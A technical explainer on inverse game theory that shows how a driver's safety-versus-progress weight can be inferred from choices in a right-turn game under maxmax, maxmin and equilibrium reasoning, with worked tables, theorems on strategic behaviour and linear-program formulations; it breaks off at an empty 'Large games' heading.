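# Inferring utilities from choices: maxmax and maxmin reasoning compared with equilibrium

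## Games, utilities and the problem of inferring them from choices

Inverse game theory studies how to infer what people value from how they act when the outcome also depends on what others do. Ordinary game theory instead starts from what each participant values and predicts what they will do. The inverse problem arises whenever an observer can see behaviour but not the motives behind it. For example, a camera above a road junction can record that a driver waited for another car to pass, but not how much the driver cared about avoiding a collision compared with getting home.

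To infer the driver's motive from a choice, the observer has to assume how the driver reasons. The driver might look only at the best result each action could bring (the maxmax rule) or only at the worst (the maxmin rule). Or the driver might respond to what the other car is doing. This is the assumption behind the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. The same wait at the same junction can imply different values under each assumption, so a wrong assumption can lead the observer to wrong conclusions about the driver.

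### Games in table form

The simplest formal description of a game is its normal form. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) gives the standard definition of a normal-form game as a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. A two-player game can be written as a table in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome, and each player's utility there measures how much that player likes it.

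Predicting a player's choice from a table of utilities requires a reasoning model, a rule that determines which action a player with given utilities will choose. *ElementaryNet* (2025), a paper on predicting human play with neural networks, uses a slightly more general notion, a function that takes a game and returns a probability for each of a player's actions. A rule that always selects a single action is the special case where that action has probability 1.

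The forward problem is to predict an action from utilities and a reasoning model, and the inverse problem is to infer the utilities from an action and a reasoning model. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, suggest some practical reasons to infer utilities. An experimenter can check whether a model of behaviour is compatible with the data by asking whether any utilities would make it fit. A market designer could adapt the rules after learning what the users value.

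### Why utilities get a formula

Two drivers with two actions each can produce four outcomes, so each driver has four utilities. With *n* players and *t* actions each, every player has *tⁿ* utilities, or 1,024 for ten players with two actions each. A few observed choices can't determine that many unknowns.

Researchers therefore usually assume that a formula with a few parameters generates all the utilities, and try to infer the parameters. Kuleshov and Schrijvers call such games succinct. In one of their examples, each player cares only about the actions of a few neighbours in a network. If every player has two actions, 8 numbers are enough to describe the utilities of a player with two neighbours, however many other players there are.

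Another common formula builds utility from quantities the observer can measure. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, give the example of drivers choosing routes on shared roads. The observer can measure the travel time, distance and number of intersections for every combination of routes, but how much each of these matters depends on the driver. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell therefore treat utility as a weighted sum of the measured quantities, with unknown weights. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, use the same form for encounters between two simulated cars at intersections without signals.

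Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, apply this idea to recorded traffic, with two quantities: safety and progress. They separate two questions that are easy to run together. One is how a physical fact, such as the gap between two cars, translates into a safety score between −1 and 1. The other is how a driver combines a safety score and a progress score into a single utility. They take the scores as given and infer the combination. Their basic version is weighted aggregation, which for two objectives amounts to:

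utility = *s* × safety + (1 − *s*) × progress

The safety weight *s* ranges from 0, for a driver who cares only about progress, to 1, for a driver who cares only about safety. The inverse problem therefore reduces to finding *s*.

A drawback of the formula is that it assumes a driver trades safety for progress at a constant rate. A given gain in progress then makes up for the same loss of safety in a frightening situation as in a comfortable one. Sarkar and colleagues also study an alternative in which a driver judges an outcome by progress alone once its safety exceeds a threshold.

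### The right-turn game

Their running example has one driver who wants to turn right and another who is going straight through. The turning driver can turn or wait, and the other can speed up or slow down. These are the turning driver's scores:

| Turning driver's action | Other car speeds up | Other car slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | safety 0.5, progress 0.1 | safety 0.8, progress 0.1 |
| Turn | safety −0.9, progress 1 | safety 0.2, progress −0.5 |

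The example also appears in Sarkar's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, where Sarkar explains that the values come from a prototype trajectory for each combination of manoeuvres. Most of the values make intuitive sense. Turning in front of an accelerating car is quick but dangerous, while a driver who waits is fairly safe but makes almost no progress.

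The last progress score is odd, because a driver who turns while the other car slows down should make decent progress, yet −0.5 is worse than the score for waiting. The thesis and the paper both print −0.5, and all later calculations with this game use it. As a result, when the other car slows down, turning scores lower than waiting on both safety and progress, so no safety weight can make turning the better reply.

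Putting the scores into the formula gives the turning driver's utility in each cell as a function of *s*. For waiting while the other car speeds up, it is 0.5*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*), which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.4*s*. The other cells work the same way:

| Turning driver's action | Other car speeds up | Other car slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.1 + 0.4*s* | 0.1 + 0.7*s* |
| Turn | 1 − 1.9*s* | −0.5 + 0.7*s* |

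### Rationalisable weights

Suppose the driver waited. Which values of *s* could account for that? Sarkar and colleagues make the question precise with a definition. Take a game with several scores per outcome, a reasoning model, and the actions that the players actually took. A parameter is rationalisable if, once it has turned the scores into utilities, the actions taken are among those that the reasoning model selects. (Game theorists also use "rationalizability" for a way of solving games, which is a different thing.)

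For example, at *s* = 0.5, waiting is worth 0.3 if the other car speeds up and 0.45 if it slows down, while turning is worth 0.05 and −0.15 respectively. Waiting is better whatever the other car does, so a driver using maxmax, maxmin or equilibrium reasoning would wait. A weight of 0.5 is therefore rationalisable under all three if the driver waited, and under none if the driver turned.

When *s* = 0, the driver cares only about progress. Waiting is worth 0.1 in both columns, and turning is worth either 1 or −0.5. A driver using maxmax compares the best cases and turns, since 1 is more than 0.1, while a driver using maxmin compares the worst cases and waits, since −0.5 is less than 0.1. Whether a weight is rationalisable therefore depends on the reasoning model. If the driver waited, a weight of 0 is rationalisable under maxmin but not under maxmax.

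Each value of *s* either passes or fails the test, and the values that pass make up the recovered set. A pass shows that a driver with that weight would have done what this driver did, but it falls well short of showing that this driver has that weight.

### Why a known reasoning model is still not enough

Knowing how a player reasons is not enough to infer their utilities from their choices. The clearest reason is that a player who doesn't care about anything could make any choice. If every outcome has the same utility, no action is better than any other. Waugh and colleagues credit this observation to Ng and Russell (2000), who made it about single decision-makers. In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) state that in games with constant payoffs, every combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. The argument also applies to maxmax and maxmin,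 because with constant utilities all actions have the same best case and the same worst case.

Rescaling causes a milder problem. Doubling all of a player's utilities, or adding 5 to each, leaves every comparison between two outcomes unchanged. All three rules rely on these comparisons, so the player's choices also stay the same, and we cannot infer the scale from them, however many we observe.

Equilibrium reasoning hides even more about a driver's utilities. Suppose the progress-only driver also enjoys seeing the other car slow down, whatever he does himself, and that this adds 1 to both entries in the right-hand column. Waiting is now worth 0.1 or 1.1, and turning is worth 1 or 0.5. A driver who responds to the other car's action behaves as before, because he gets the bonus with either choice. He still turns if the other car speeds up and waits if it slows down. But a maxmax driver switches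 from turning to waiting, and a maxmin driver switches from waiting to turning. An observer who assumes equilibrium could therefore never detect the bonus from this driver's choices, but one who assumes maxmax or maxmin sometimes could.

The usual remedy is to normalise. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each player's parameters to sum to 1, so they cannot all be zero or all be doubled. Weighted aggregation already meets this requirement, because *s* and 1 − *s* always sum to 1. In the right-turn game it also rules out the indifferent driver, since no value of *s* makes all four utilities equal. Normalising does not always rule out constant utilities, however. Kuleshov and Schrijvers point out that some satisfy the constraint in their network games, so the analyst needs a further criterion for choosing among the candidates.

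Even in the right-turn game, a wide range of weights is consistent with the driver's choice. Waiting beats turning in both columns at *s* = 0.9, just as it does at 0.5, so a driver who waits might be mildly or extremely careful. Conversely, if the driver turned while the other car was slowing down, no weight is rationalisable under equilibrium reasoning. Waugh and colleagues expect such cases in practice, because people make mistakes and the observer's description of their situation is only approximate.

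Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, list the standard responses when many candidate payoffs fit the observed choices: assume a formula with few parameters, pick one candidate by a principle fixed in advance, or build errors into the reasoning model. They prefer to recover the entire set of payoffs that fit and select from it later, when the purpose is clear.

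Their results also show that extra data helps less than it might seem to. If a player with two actions always takes the second, equilibrium requires only that the second be at least as good as the first. If the same player takes the first action once in a million rounds, equilibrium requires the two actions to be exactly equally good, because otherwise the player would never take the worse one. The two cases imply very different sets of utilities, but any realistic record of play will look the same in both. Barbara and colleagues prove that this makes it essentially impossible to learn the set of utilities for exact equilibria in general. It becomes possible if the players take every action they use with at least some minimum frequency.

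All of this assumes that the observer has the right reasoning model. If not, the ambiguity is greater, because different pairs of weight and reasoning model can explain the same action. Sarkar and colleagues warn that a model that allows for human error can explain any mismatch as a mistake by the driver, however wrong the model's utilities are.

### Where the problem comes from

Economists studied this problem first. According to Sarkar, Paul Samuelson wanted to describe consumers without mentioning utility, and proposed a consistency condition on choices: someone who picks one bundle of goods over another does not, other things being equal, also pick the second over the first. Most later work on "revealed preference" reintroduced utility, building on a 1967 paper by Sydney Afriat that set out when some utility function can account for a set of observed purchases. Economists have since derived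 similar conditions for Nash equilibrium and other models of behaviour, and have used the method in laboratory experiments. In 2002 James Andreoni and John Miller applied it to the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another, and found that only about a quarter of the participants were selfish money-maximisers.

Computer scientists came to the question through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a single decision-maker's goals from demonstrations and has helped to build helicopter autopilots. Waugh and colleagues argued that this approach is inadequate when several people respond to one another, and rebuilt it around regret, the amount a player could have gained by acting differently. Computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable even with two players, but Kuleshov and Schrijvers then showed that for many succinct games an efficient algorithm can find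 utilities that fit a given equilibrium. Recent work deals with messier data. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes inference from Nash equilibrium as generally ill-posed and instead uses a version of equilibrium in which players make errors. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, look for utilities that minimize how much the players could have gained in total by deviating. In a simulated market of competing producers, their estimates stayed accurate despite noisy and inconsistent observations, while an older family of methods failed. Almost all of this research assumes that players respond to one another in some kind of equilibrium. Sarkar and colleagues knew of no earlier revealed-preference work on driving that combined several objectives with maxmax or maxmin reasoning, in which a player ignores what the others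 want.

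## How maxmax, maxmin and equilibrium players choose

Inferring a driver's safety weight from a choice means running a reasoning model backwards, which is easier to follow after running the models forwards. Take the right-turn game again, and suppose the turning driver has a safety weight of 0.2, so he cares mostly about progress. His utilities are then:

| Turning driver's action | Other car speeds up | Other car slows down | Best case | Worst case |
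|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Turn | 0.62 | −0.36 | 0.62 | −0.36 |

### The rules as formulas

Write *u*(*a*, *b*) for the utility a player gets from action *a* when the other player takes action *b*. Each rule picks the action *a* that makes a certain number as large as possible:

- Maxmax: the maximum of *u*(*a*, *b*) over all *b*.
- Maxmin: the minimum of *u*(*a*, *b*) over all *b*.
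- Best response to a particular *b*: *u*(*a*, *b*) itself.

A maxmax driver compares 0.62 with 0.24 and turns, while a maxmin driver compares −0.36 with 0.18 and waits. Neither choice depends on what the other driver wants, because neither calculation uses the other driver's utilities.

The best-response formula can't be used until *b* is fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, the other driver's action must also be a best response, so the other driver's utilities matter too. Suppose the other driver is in a hurry and prefers speeding up whatever the turning driver does. Speeding up is then a dominant action, so the other driver speeds up in equilibrium. The turning driver compares 0.62 for turning with 0.18 for waiting, and turns. If the other driver instead prefers slowing down whatever the turning driver does, the turning driver compares −0.36 for turning with 0.24 for waiting, and waits.

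Turning when the other car is speeding up and waiting when it is slowing down seems perverse. This happens partly because the safety weight is low, so a progress score of 1 outweighs a safety score of −0.9, and partly because turning in front of a slowing car has an odd progress score of −0.5.

Real drivers often have no dominant action. Suppose the other driver prefers to speed up if the turning driver waits, but to slow down if the turning driver turns, to avoid a near miss. Then no pair of definite actions is an equilibrium. If the turning driver waits, the other speeds up, and turning becomes the better choice. But if the turning driver turns, the other slows down, and waiting becomes better again. In the only equilibrium, both drivers choose at random, with probabilities that leave each indifferent between their two actions.

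Suppose slowing down is worth 0 to the other driver, speeding up past a waiting car is worth 1, and speeding up towards a turning car is worth −1. The other driver is then indifferent when the turning driver turns half the time. If speeding up towards a turning car is worth −3 instead, the turning driver turns only a quarter of the time, although his own utilities haven't changed. There can also be several equilibria. If the other driver preferred to speed up at a turning car and slow down for a waiting one, there would be one equilibrium where the first driver turns and the other speeds up, and another where the first driver waits and the other slows down. The equilibrium condition wouldn't determine which to expect.

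### What makes a rule strategic

Equilibrium players seem to think about other people in a way that maxmax and maxmin players don't, but this difference is hard to state precisely. In *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown explain that a rule that doesn't mention beliefs about others might have an equivalent form that does. They therefore define strategic behaviour by how choices respond to changes in payoffs, using two conditions.

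The first is other responsiveness. A rule is other responsive if changing only the other players' utilities changes the behaviour it produces in at least one game.

The second is dominance responsiveness, a weak form of self-interest. An action strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher utility whatever the other players do. If an action strictly dominates all the others in one game but is strictly dominated by another action in a second game of the same size, a dominance-responsive rule must behave differently in the two games. The rule doesn't have to choose the dominant action in the first game, and its behavior may change in any way.

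A rule is strategic if it is both other responsive and dominance responsive. Wright and Leyton-Brown made these conditions easy to satisfy so that a rule that fails either is clearly nonstrategic. Equilibrium reasoning meets both conditions. It is other responsive, as the example of the hurried and cautious drivers shows. It is also dominance responsive, because a player who best responds always takes a strictly dominant action if there is one, and never takes a strictly dominated one.

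By this definition, players can be nonstrategic even if they hold beliefs about others. In level-*k* models, level-0 players follow a simple rule, level-1 players best respond to level 0, level-2 players best respond to level 1, and so on. Suppose level 0 chooses at random. A level-1 driver in the right-turn game then expects each column half the time, values waiting at 0.21 and turning at 0.13, and waits. This driver responds optimally to a belief about the other driver, but is nonstrategic because the belief would be the same whatever the other driver wanted. Strategic behaviour therefore starts at level 2. If level-0 players instead respond to their own payoffs, as maxmax players do, strategic behaviour starts at level 1.

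### Why maxmax and maxmin are nonstrategic

Suppose two games have the same players and actions, and player 1 has the same utilities in both, but the other players' utilities may differ. The best case for each of player 1's actions is the largest of player 1's own utilities for that action, so it is the same in both games. The same actions therefore have the highest best case, and a maxmax player behaves identically in both games. Since this holds for every such pair of games, maxmax is not other responsive, so it is not strategic. The same argument applies to maxmin, using the worst case, which is player 1's smallest utility for each action, instead of the best case.

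Maxmax and maxmin are both dominance responsive. If one action strictly dominates another, it has a better best case and a better worst case. When the others play whatever is worst for the dominating action, the dominated action does even worse, so its worst case must be lower. A similar argument works for the best case. Like equilibrium players, maxmax and maxmin players therefore always take a strictly dominant action when there is one, and never take a strictly dominated one. They are self-interested and can be quite sensible, but they ignore what the other players want.

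### Scoring outcomes with a single number

Checking directly whether a rule meets the definition of strategic means considering every possible pair of games. Wright and Leyton-Brown's main result gives an easier test. A strategic player has to track at least two things about each outcome: how good it is for them and how good it is for others. A player whose rule first reduces each outcome to a single number should therefore be unable to reason strategically.

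An elementary rule works in two stages. It first applies the same scoring function to every cell of the table, turning the players' utilities in that cell into one number. It then chooses an action using only the table of scores, by any method, however complicated.

One real number can hold any amount of information, which leaves a loophole. A score could combine utilities of 0.62 and 0.35 into 0.6325 by alternating their digits, and the second stage could then recover both. Wright and Leyton-Brown rule this out with a "no smuggling" condition. The score must either depend on one player's utility alone or lose some information about every player, meaning that for each player, at least two sets of utilities that differ for that player receive the same score.

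Maxmax and maxmin are elementary, since the score can be the player's own utility. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is also elementary. The regret of an outcome is how much more the player could have got by best responding to the other player's action. The rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. With a safety weight of 0.2, waiting has a regret of 0.44 if the other car speeds up and turning has a regret of 0.60 if it slows down, so the driver waits.

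Minimax regret is cautious in a different way from maxmin. The driver who cares only about progress waits under maxmin but turns under minimax regret. Waiting could mean getting 0.1 instead of 1, a regret of 0.9, while turning could at worst mean getting −0.5 instead of 0.1, a regret of 0.6. Regret compares actions within a column, so a bonus that the driver gets whenever the other car slows down doesn't affect the choice. Such a bonus doesn't affect equilibrium reasoning either, but minimax regret, like maxmin, ignores the other driver's utilities.

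Some elementary rules are other responsive, because they take account of other people's utilities, but fail the test of self-interest. One is to aim for the outcome with the highest total payoff, and another is to aim for the one with the smallest difference between the players' payoffs. Suppose one action always gives the player 3 and the other person 1, while a second always gives the player 1 and the other person 3. The total is 4 and the difference is 2 in every cell, so neither rule gives a reason to choose one action over the other. Swapping the payoffs turns the player's dominant action into a dominated one, but doesn't change the totals or differences, so the behaviour stays the same.

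This example contains most of the proof of the general theorem that **a dominance-responsive rule is strategic if and only if it is not elementary.** An elementary rule is nonstrategic because it is either not other responsive or not dominance responsive. If its score depends only on the player's own utility, changing other people's utilities does not affect the rule's choice, so the rule is not other responsive. Otherwise, the no-smuggling condition supplies two sets of utilities with the same score but different values for the player. Assigning one set to each of two actions, then swapping them, creates two games like those above. The rule behaves the same way in both games, so it is not dominance responsive.

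Conversely, a rule that is dominance responsive but nonstrategic must fail the other condition, so it never responds to other players' utilities. Scoring each outcome by the player's own utility therefore keeps all the information the rule uses, so the rule is elementary.

The theorem is most useful when a computer learns a rule from data, because nobody can tell by looking at a large neural network whether it has learned to anticipate other players. *ElementaryNet* avoids this problem by using a network whose structure rules out strategic behaviour.

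Mixtures of rules are harder to classify. A player who sometimes follows maxmax and sometimes aims for the highest total payoff is not following an elementary rule. Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that mixtures of elementary rules are still nonstrategic if their scores jointly satisfy a no-smuggling condition. But in a two-player game, a player who knows their own utility and the total can subtract to find the other player's utility, so the proof doesn't cover this mixture. Researchers can still call such mixtures nonstrategic for the more traditional reason that none of the component rules involves predicting what anyone else will do.

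### When maxmin and equilibrium coincide

Maxmin players act as if the other player were out to get them. In a two-player zero-sum game this is true, because whatever one player gains the other loses. Suppose the other driver's utility is exactly the negative of the turning driver's, and let the turning driver choose at random if he wants to. If he turns with probability *p*, his expected utility is

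- 0.18 + 0.44*p* if the other car speeds up
- 0.24 − 0.60*p* if the other car slows down.

The first rises with *p* and the second falls, so the worse of the two is highest when they are equal, at *p* = 3/52, or about 6%. This guarantees him about 0.205, compared with 0.18 if he always waits. The other driver can keep him from getting more than 0.205 by speeding up with probability 15/26, or about 58%, which makes turning and waiting equally good for him. Neither driver can then gain by changing strategy, so this is also the Nash equilibrium.

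John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same thing happens in every finite two-player zero-sum game, provided players can randomise (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026, *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*). In this game, a maxmin driver who has to pick a definite action would wait, but there is no equilibrium in definite actions. Sarkar and colleagues use maxmin without randomisation in their analysis of traffic. Whether players can randomise doesn't matter for maxmax, because mixing in a second action can never improve on the best possible outcome.

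Wright and Leyton-Brown say maxmin is still not strategic, because a player who follows it would treat every game as zero-sum. An equilibrium driver might act differently if the other driver turned out to be friendly, while a maxmin driver would carry on as before. But an observer who saw only zero-sum games could not tell the two apart.

### Optimism and pessimism about sensible opponents

Players who follow plain maxmax or maxmin consider every action the other player could take, including ones no sensible person would take. *Optimism and pessimism in strategic interactions under ignorance* (Guarino and Ziegler, 2022) studies players who consider only the actions they think the other might take, without assigning probabilities to them. An optimist looks at the best case within this set of actions and a pessimist at the worst. Plain maxmax and maxmin are the special case where the set contains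 every action. If it contains only one, optimists and pessimists choose the same way, by best responding to it.

Their main example, which also appears in the preprint of the paper, shows how this can make pessimism strategic. Ann chooses a row and Bob a column, and each cell gives Ann's utility followed by Bob's:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Middle | 4, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
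| Bottom | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If Ann thinks Bob might do anything, every row has a worst case of 1, so a pessimistic Ann is indifferent between them. But Bob always does better with Centre than with Right. Once Ann notices this and rules out Right, the worst cases become 2 for Top, 1 for Middle and 2 for Bottom, so she no longer chooses Middle. If Bob's utilities changed to make Right attractive, she would be indifferent again. Her choice therefore depends on Bob's utilities, even though she is as pessimistic as before.

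The same change can reverse the choices in the right-turn game. If the other driver is certain to speed up, a pessimist who realises this turns, while a plain maxmin driver waits. If the other driver is certain to slow down, an optimist who realises this waits, while a plain maxmax driver turns.

Guarino and Ziegler also ask what happens if the players take into account each other's attitudes, each other's beliefs about those attitudes, and so on. Suppose Ann and Bob are both optimists. An optimist best responds to the one action they hope the other player will take. Bottom is not Ann's best response to any action, so Bob can rule it out. Left is then Bob's best response to either of her remaining rows, and Ann's best response to Left is Middle, so the only prediction is Middle and Left. If both are pessimists, the same process rules out only Right and leaves all three of Ann's rows possible.

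Guarino and Ziegler prove that this pattern is general, so every action that survives the process for optimists also survives it for pessimists. They conclude that pessimism of this kind has less "identification power", meaning that observed behaviour can rule out less. The result applies to players who reason about one another, but not to plain maxmax and maxmin, each of which usually selects a single action.

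A player can also be partly optimistic. In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz proposed giving some weight to the best case and the rest to the worst. With weight *π* on the best case, waiting is worth 0.18 + 0.06*π* to our driver and turning is worth −0.36 + 0.98*π*, so he turns if *π* is above about 0.59. The rule is still nonstrategic if *π* is a fixed feature of the driver's personality.

Lee and Walrand (2009), in *Optimism in Games with Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty*, instead let players choose how optimistic to be, knowing that the other player will respond. In one of their examples, two firms decide how much to produce without knowing each other's costs. An optimistic firm expects its rival to produce little, so it produces more. If costs are low enough, optimism is the better attitude whatever the rival's attitude, so a firm that seems optimistic by temperament could have chosen optimism in response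 to competition. But when the firms face the same range of possible costs, both would earn more if both were pessimistic, because they would produce less and the price would be higher.

### When each rule is reasonable

Maxmin makes most sense when a player knows little about the others and can't tolerate a bad outcome. It requires no knowledge of the others' utilities and guarantees a minimum payoff whatever they do. Hargreaves Heap and Seven add that it protects players when they fail to coordinate. One of their games has two equilibria, and maxmin guarantees each player a payoff of 2. If each player instead aims for one of the equilibria at random, they often choose different ones, and their average payoff is only 1.75.

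Maxmin players pass up gains that depend on trust. In one version of the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they both hunt stags and 2 each if they both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter gets 3. A maxmin player hunts hares because the worst payoff from doing so is 2, compared with 1 from hunting stags. Two maxmin players therefore get 2 each instead of 4, even though both hunting stags is an equilibrium.

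When both players use maxmin, both can end up better off than in equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give the example of two rivals who divide their resources between weapons and production, then split the total output in proportion to their weapons. In equilibrium, each spends half on weapons. A maxmin player spends only about 41%, because in the worst case the rival spends everything on weapons and produces nothing, which leaves less output to win. If both do this, they split a larger output equally, and each is about 17% better off than in equilibrium. The arrangement is fragile, because either could gain a little by arming more while the other kept to maxmin.

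To see how common such cases are, they examined all 60,480 distinct symmetric games with three actions in which each player ranks the nine outcomes without ties. A third of these games have exactly one equilibrium in definite actions. In about 73% of that third, maxmin players end up at the equilibrium. Both do worse than at the equilibrium in 23%, and both do better in 4%. So when the two rules lead to different results, equilibrium is usually better for both players. These percentages give every game equal weight, so they don't measure how often maxmin would leave players worse off in real life.

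Maxmax offers no protection against a bad outcome. Our maxmax driver risks −0.36 for the chance of 0.62. The rule is easiest to defend when the players want the same outcome. In the Stag Hunt, two maxmax players both hunt the stag and get 4 each. The rule works badly when the players prefer different outcomes. In the Battle of the Sexes, which Guarino and Ziegler also discuss, two people want to meet but prefer different places. If both follow maxmax, each goes to their own favourite place and both get nothing.

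Equilibrium reasoning requires more of players than maxmax or maxmin reasoning does. They need to know a good deal about each other's utilities and correctly predict what the others will do. If there are several equilibria, they also need some way to settle on the same one. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that nobody knows the equilibrium strategy for chess. The assumption that people play an equilibrium is more plausible in simple situations they meet often, where they can learn from experience what to expect. A road junction might qualify, since drivers pass through junctions every day, but they rarely know how much of a hurry the other driver is in. Which rule describes drivers best is therefore an empirical question, and laboratory games offer a cleaner test than traffic does because the experimenter sets the payoffs.

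## Inferring utilities from equilibrium play with linear constraints

Utilities are easier to infer under equilibrium than under maxmax or maxmin reasoning. In equilibrium, each player best responds to what the others actually do, so an observer who saw those actions only has to compare the player's action with the alternatives in the matching column of the payoff table.

### From a choice to an inequality

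Suppose the turning driver waited and the other car sped up. If this was an equilibrium, waiting must be at least as good for him as turning, given that the other car speeds up. Waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.4*s* in that column and turning is worth 1 − 1.9*s*, so

0.1 + 0.4*s* ≥ 1 − 1.9*s*

This simplifies to 2.3*s* ≥ 0.9, so *s* must be at least 9/23, or about 0.391. The driver gains 1.4 points of safety and loses 0.9 points of progress by waiting, so his choice to wait implies that a point of safety is worth at least about 0.64 points of progress to him.

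The same comparison works for the other three outcomes:

| Turning driver | Other car | Condition | Recovered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited | Sped up | 0.1 + 0.4*s* ≥ 1 − 1.9*s* | 0.391 to 1 |
| Waited | Slowed down | 0.1 + 0.7*s* ≥ −0.5 + 0.7*s* | 0 to 1 |
| Turned | Sped up | 1 − 1.9*s* ≥ 0.1 + 0.4*s* | 0 to 0.391 |
| Turned | Slowed down | −0.5 + 0.7*s* ≥ 0.1 + 0.7*s* | none |

When the other car slows down, *s* cancels out, so a wait reveals nothing about the driver.

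For the general case, let *wⱼ* be the weight on objective *j* and *uⱼ*(*a*, *b*) the player's score on that objective. If the player chose *a*° and the other player chose *b*°, then for every alternative action *a*:

Σⱼ *wⱼ* [*uⱼ*(*a*°, *b*°) − *uⱼ*(*a*, *b*°)] ≥ 0

The observer knows the numbers in brackets, so only the weights are unknown and each comparison is a linear inequality. A player with five actions gives four such inequalities. If drivers cared about comfort as well as safety and progress, the possible weights would form a triangle, and each inequality would cut off part of it along a straight line. The remaining region is convex, so any average of two rationalisable sets of weights is also rationalisable.

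The other driver's action must also be a best response, but that condition involves only the other driver's utilities, so the observer can infer each driver's weight separately. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) built a general method on this separation in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each player, the method holds everyone else at their observed behaviour and solves an ordinary one-person inference problem. They proved that the observed behaviour is then approximately an equilibrium under the inferred utilities, even in games with many steps.

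They also found that utilities inferred this way can produce bad behaviour when the other players change. This makes sense, because the inequalities cover only what the others actually did. In the right-turn game, the formula compensates for this because the same *s* determines all four utilities. Without a formula, we could see a driver wait for an accelerating car and learn nothing about what he would do if it slowed down.

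### The linear program

Sarkar and colleagues turn these inequalities into a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the constraints and the quantity to maximise are all linear:

- Maximise Σⱼ *wⱼ* *uⱼ*(*a*°, *b*°), the utility of the outcome that occurred.
- Satisfy the inequality above for every alternative action.
- Make the weights sum to 1.

The program also needs the unstated condition that no weight is negative. Otherwise, a safety weight of 10 and a progress weight of −9 would satisfy every constraint after the driver waited for the accelerating car. The quantity to maximise, 0.1 + 0.4*s*, would grow without limit as *s* increased, so the program would have no solution.

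Negative weights can also explain choices that should count as mistakes. Suppose turning were worse than waiting by 0.6 on safety and by 0.3 on progress. No driver who wants both would turn, but a driver with a safety weight of −2 and a progress weight of 3 would, because the negative weight means he prefers danger.

With nonnegative weights, the solution is *s* = 1. This describes a driver who doesn't care about progress at all, although a driver with a weight of 0.4 would also have waited. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that all weights that satisfy the constraints are equally consistent with the choice.

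The maximisation puts as much weight as it can on whichever score is higher in the outcome that occurred. After a wait, the higher score is safety, so the solution is 1, even when the other car slowed down and the wait was uninformative. After a turn in front of an accelerating car, the higher score is progress, so the solution is 0. An analyst who treated these solutions as the drivers' actual weights would conclude that these drivers had weights of 0 or 1, even if all their weights were close to 0.4.

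More observations can narrow the range. Suppose the same driver later reaches a junction where the oncoming car is further away. Turning there scores 0.1 on safety and 0.9 on progress, while waiting scores 0.6 and 0.1. If he turns, 0.9 − 0.8*s* ≥ 0.1 + 0.5*s*, so *s* is at most 0.615. Together, the two choices put his weight between 0.391 and 0.615. This assumes his weight was the same on both occasions. If it wasn't, the combined constraints could exclude every weight, or leave a range that misses his true weight on at least one occasion.

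### Repeated play and correlated equilibrium

An observer who sees the same game played many times can use the frequency of each combination of actions. The natural equilibrium concept is correlated equilibrium, which allows the players' choices to be linked. Waugh and colleagues give the example of a traffic light, which in effect draws a combination of actions and shows each driver their part. The distribution of combinations is a correlated equilibrium if no driver could do better on average by departing from their part. A Nash equilibrium is the special case where the players choose independently.

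Let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of encounters in which the player chose *a* and the other chose *b*. Then for every action *a* and every alternative *a*′:

Σ_b *p*(*a*, *b*) [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0

In other words, when the player chose *a*, switching to *a*′ would not have been better on average. The shares come from the data, so the condition is still linear in the weights.

Here are three imaginary records of 100 encounters between drivers playing the right-turn game. In all of them, the turning driver waits 80 times and the other car speeds up 75 times:

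| Record | Wait, speeds up | Wait, slows down | Turn, speeds up | Turn, slows down | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.304 only |
| B | 55 | 25 | 20 | 0 | 0.273 to 0.391 |
| C | 65 | 15 | 10 | 10 | none |

In record A the other car speeds up three-quarters of the time whatever the turning driver does, so the choices are independent. He both turns and waits against the same mixture, so he must be indifferent between the two, which requires a weight of exactly 7/23. In record B he turns only when the other car speeds up. This gives him a reason to follow each instruction, so a range of weights fits. In record C half of his turns happen when the other car slows down, which is when turning is the worse choice. Justifying his turns requires a weight below 0.131 and justifying his waits requires one above 0.331, so no weight fits.

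Record A gives an exact answer, but if the other car had slowed down for 6 of the 20 turns instead of 5, no weight would fit. A real sample will rarely match an equilibrium exactly, so methods for real data usually accept an approximate fit.

The condition multiplies probabilities by utilities, so, as Kuleshov and Schrijvers point out, it is linear in either one when the other is known. Finding a Nash equilibrium is harder than finding a correlated one because the probabilities must also come from independent choices, which is not a linear requirement. An observer who has already seen the equilibrium doesn't have to impose that requirement.

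Multiple equilibria are also less of a problem for inferring utilities than for predicting play. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) assumes that both players follow the same correlated equilibrium, but it does not assume that the observer knows how they settled on it.

### Large games

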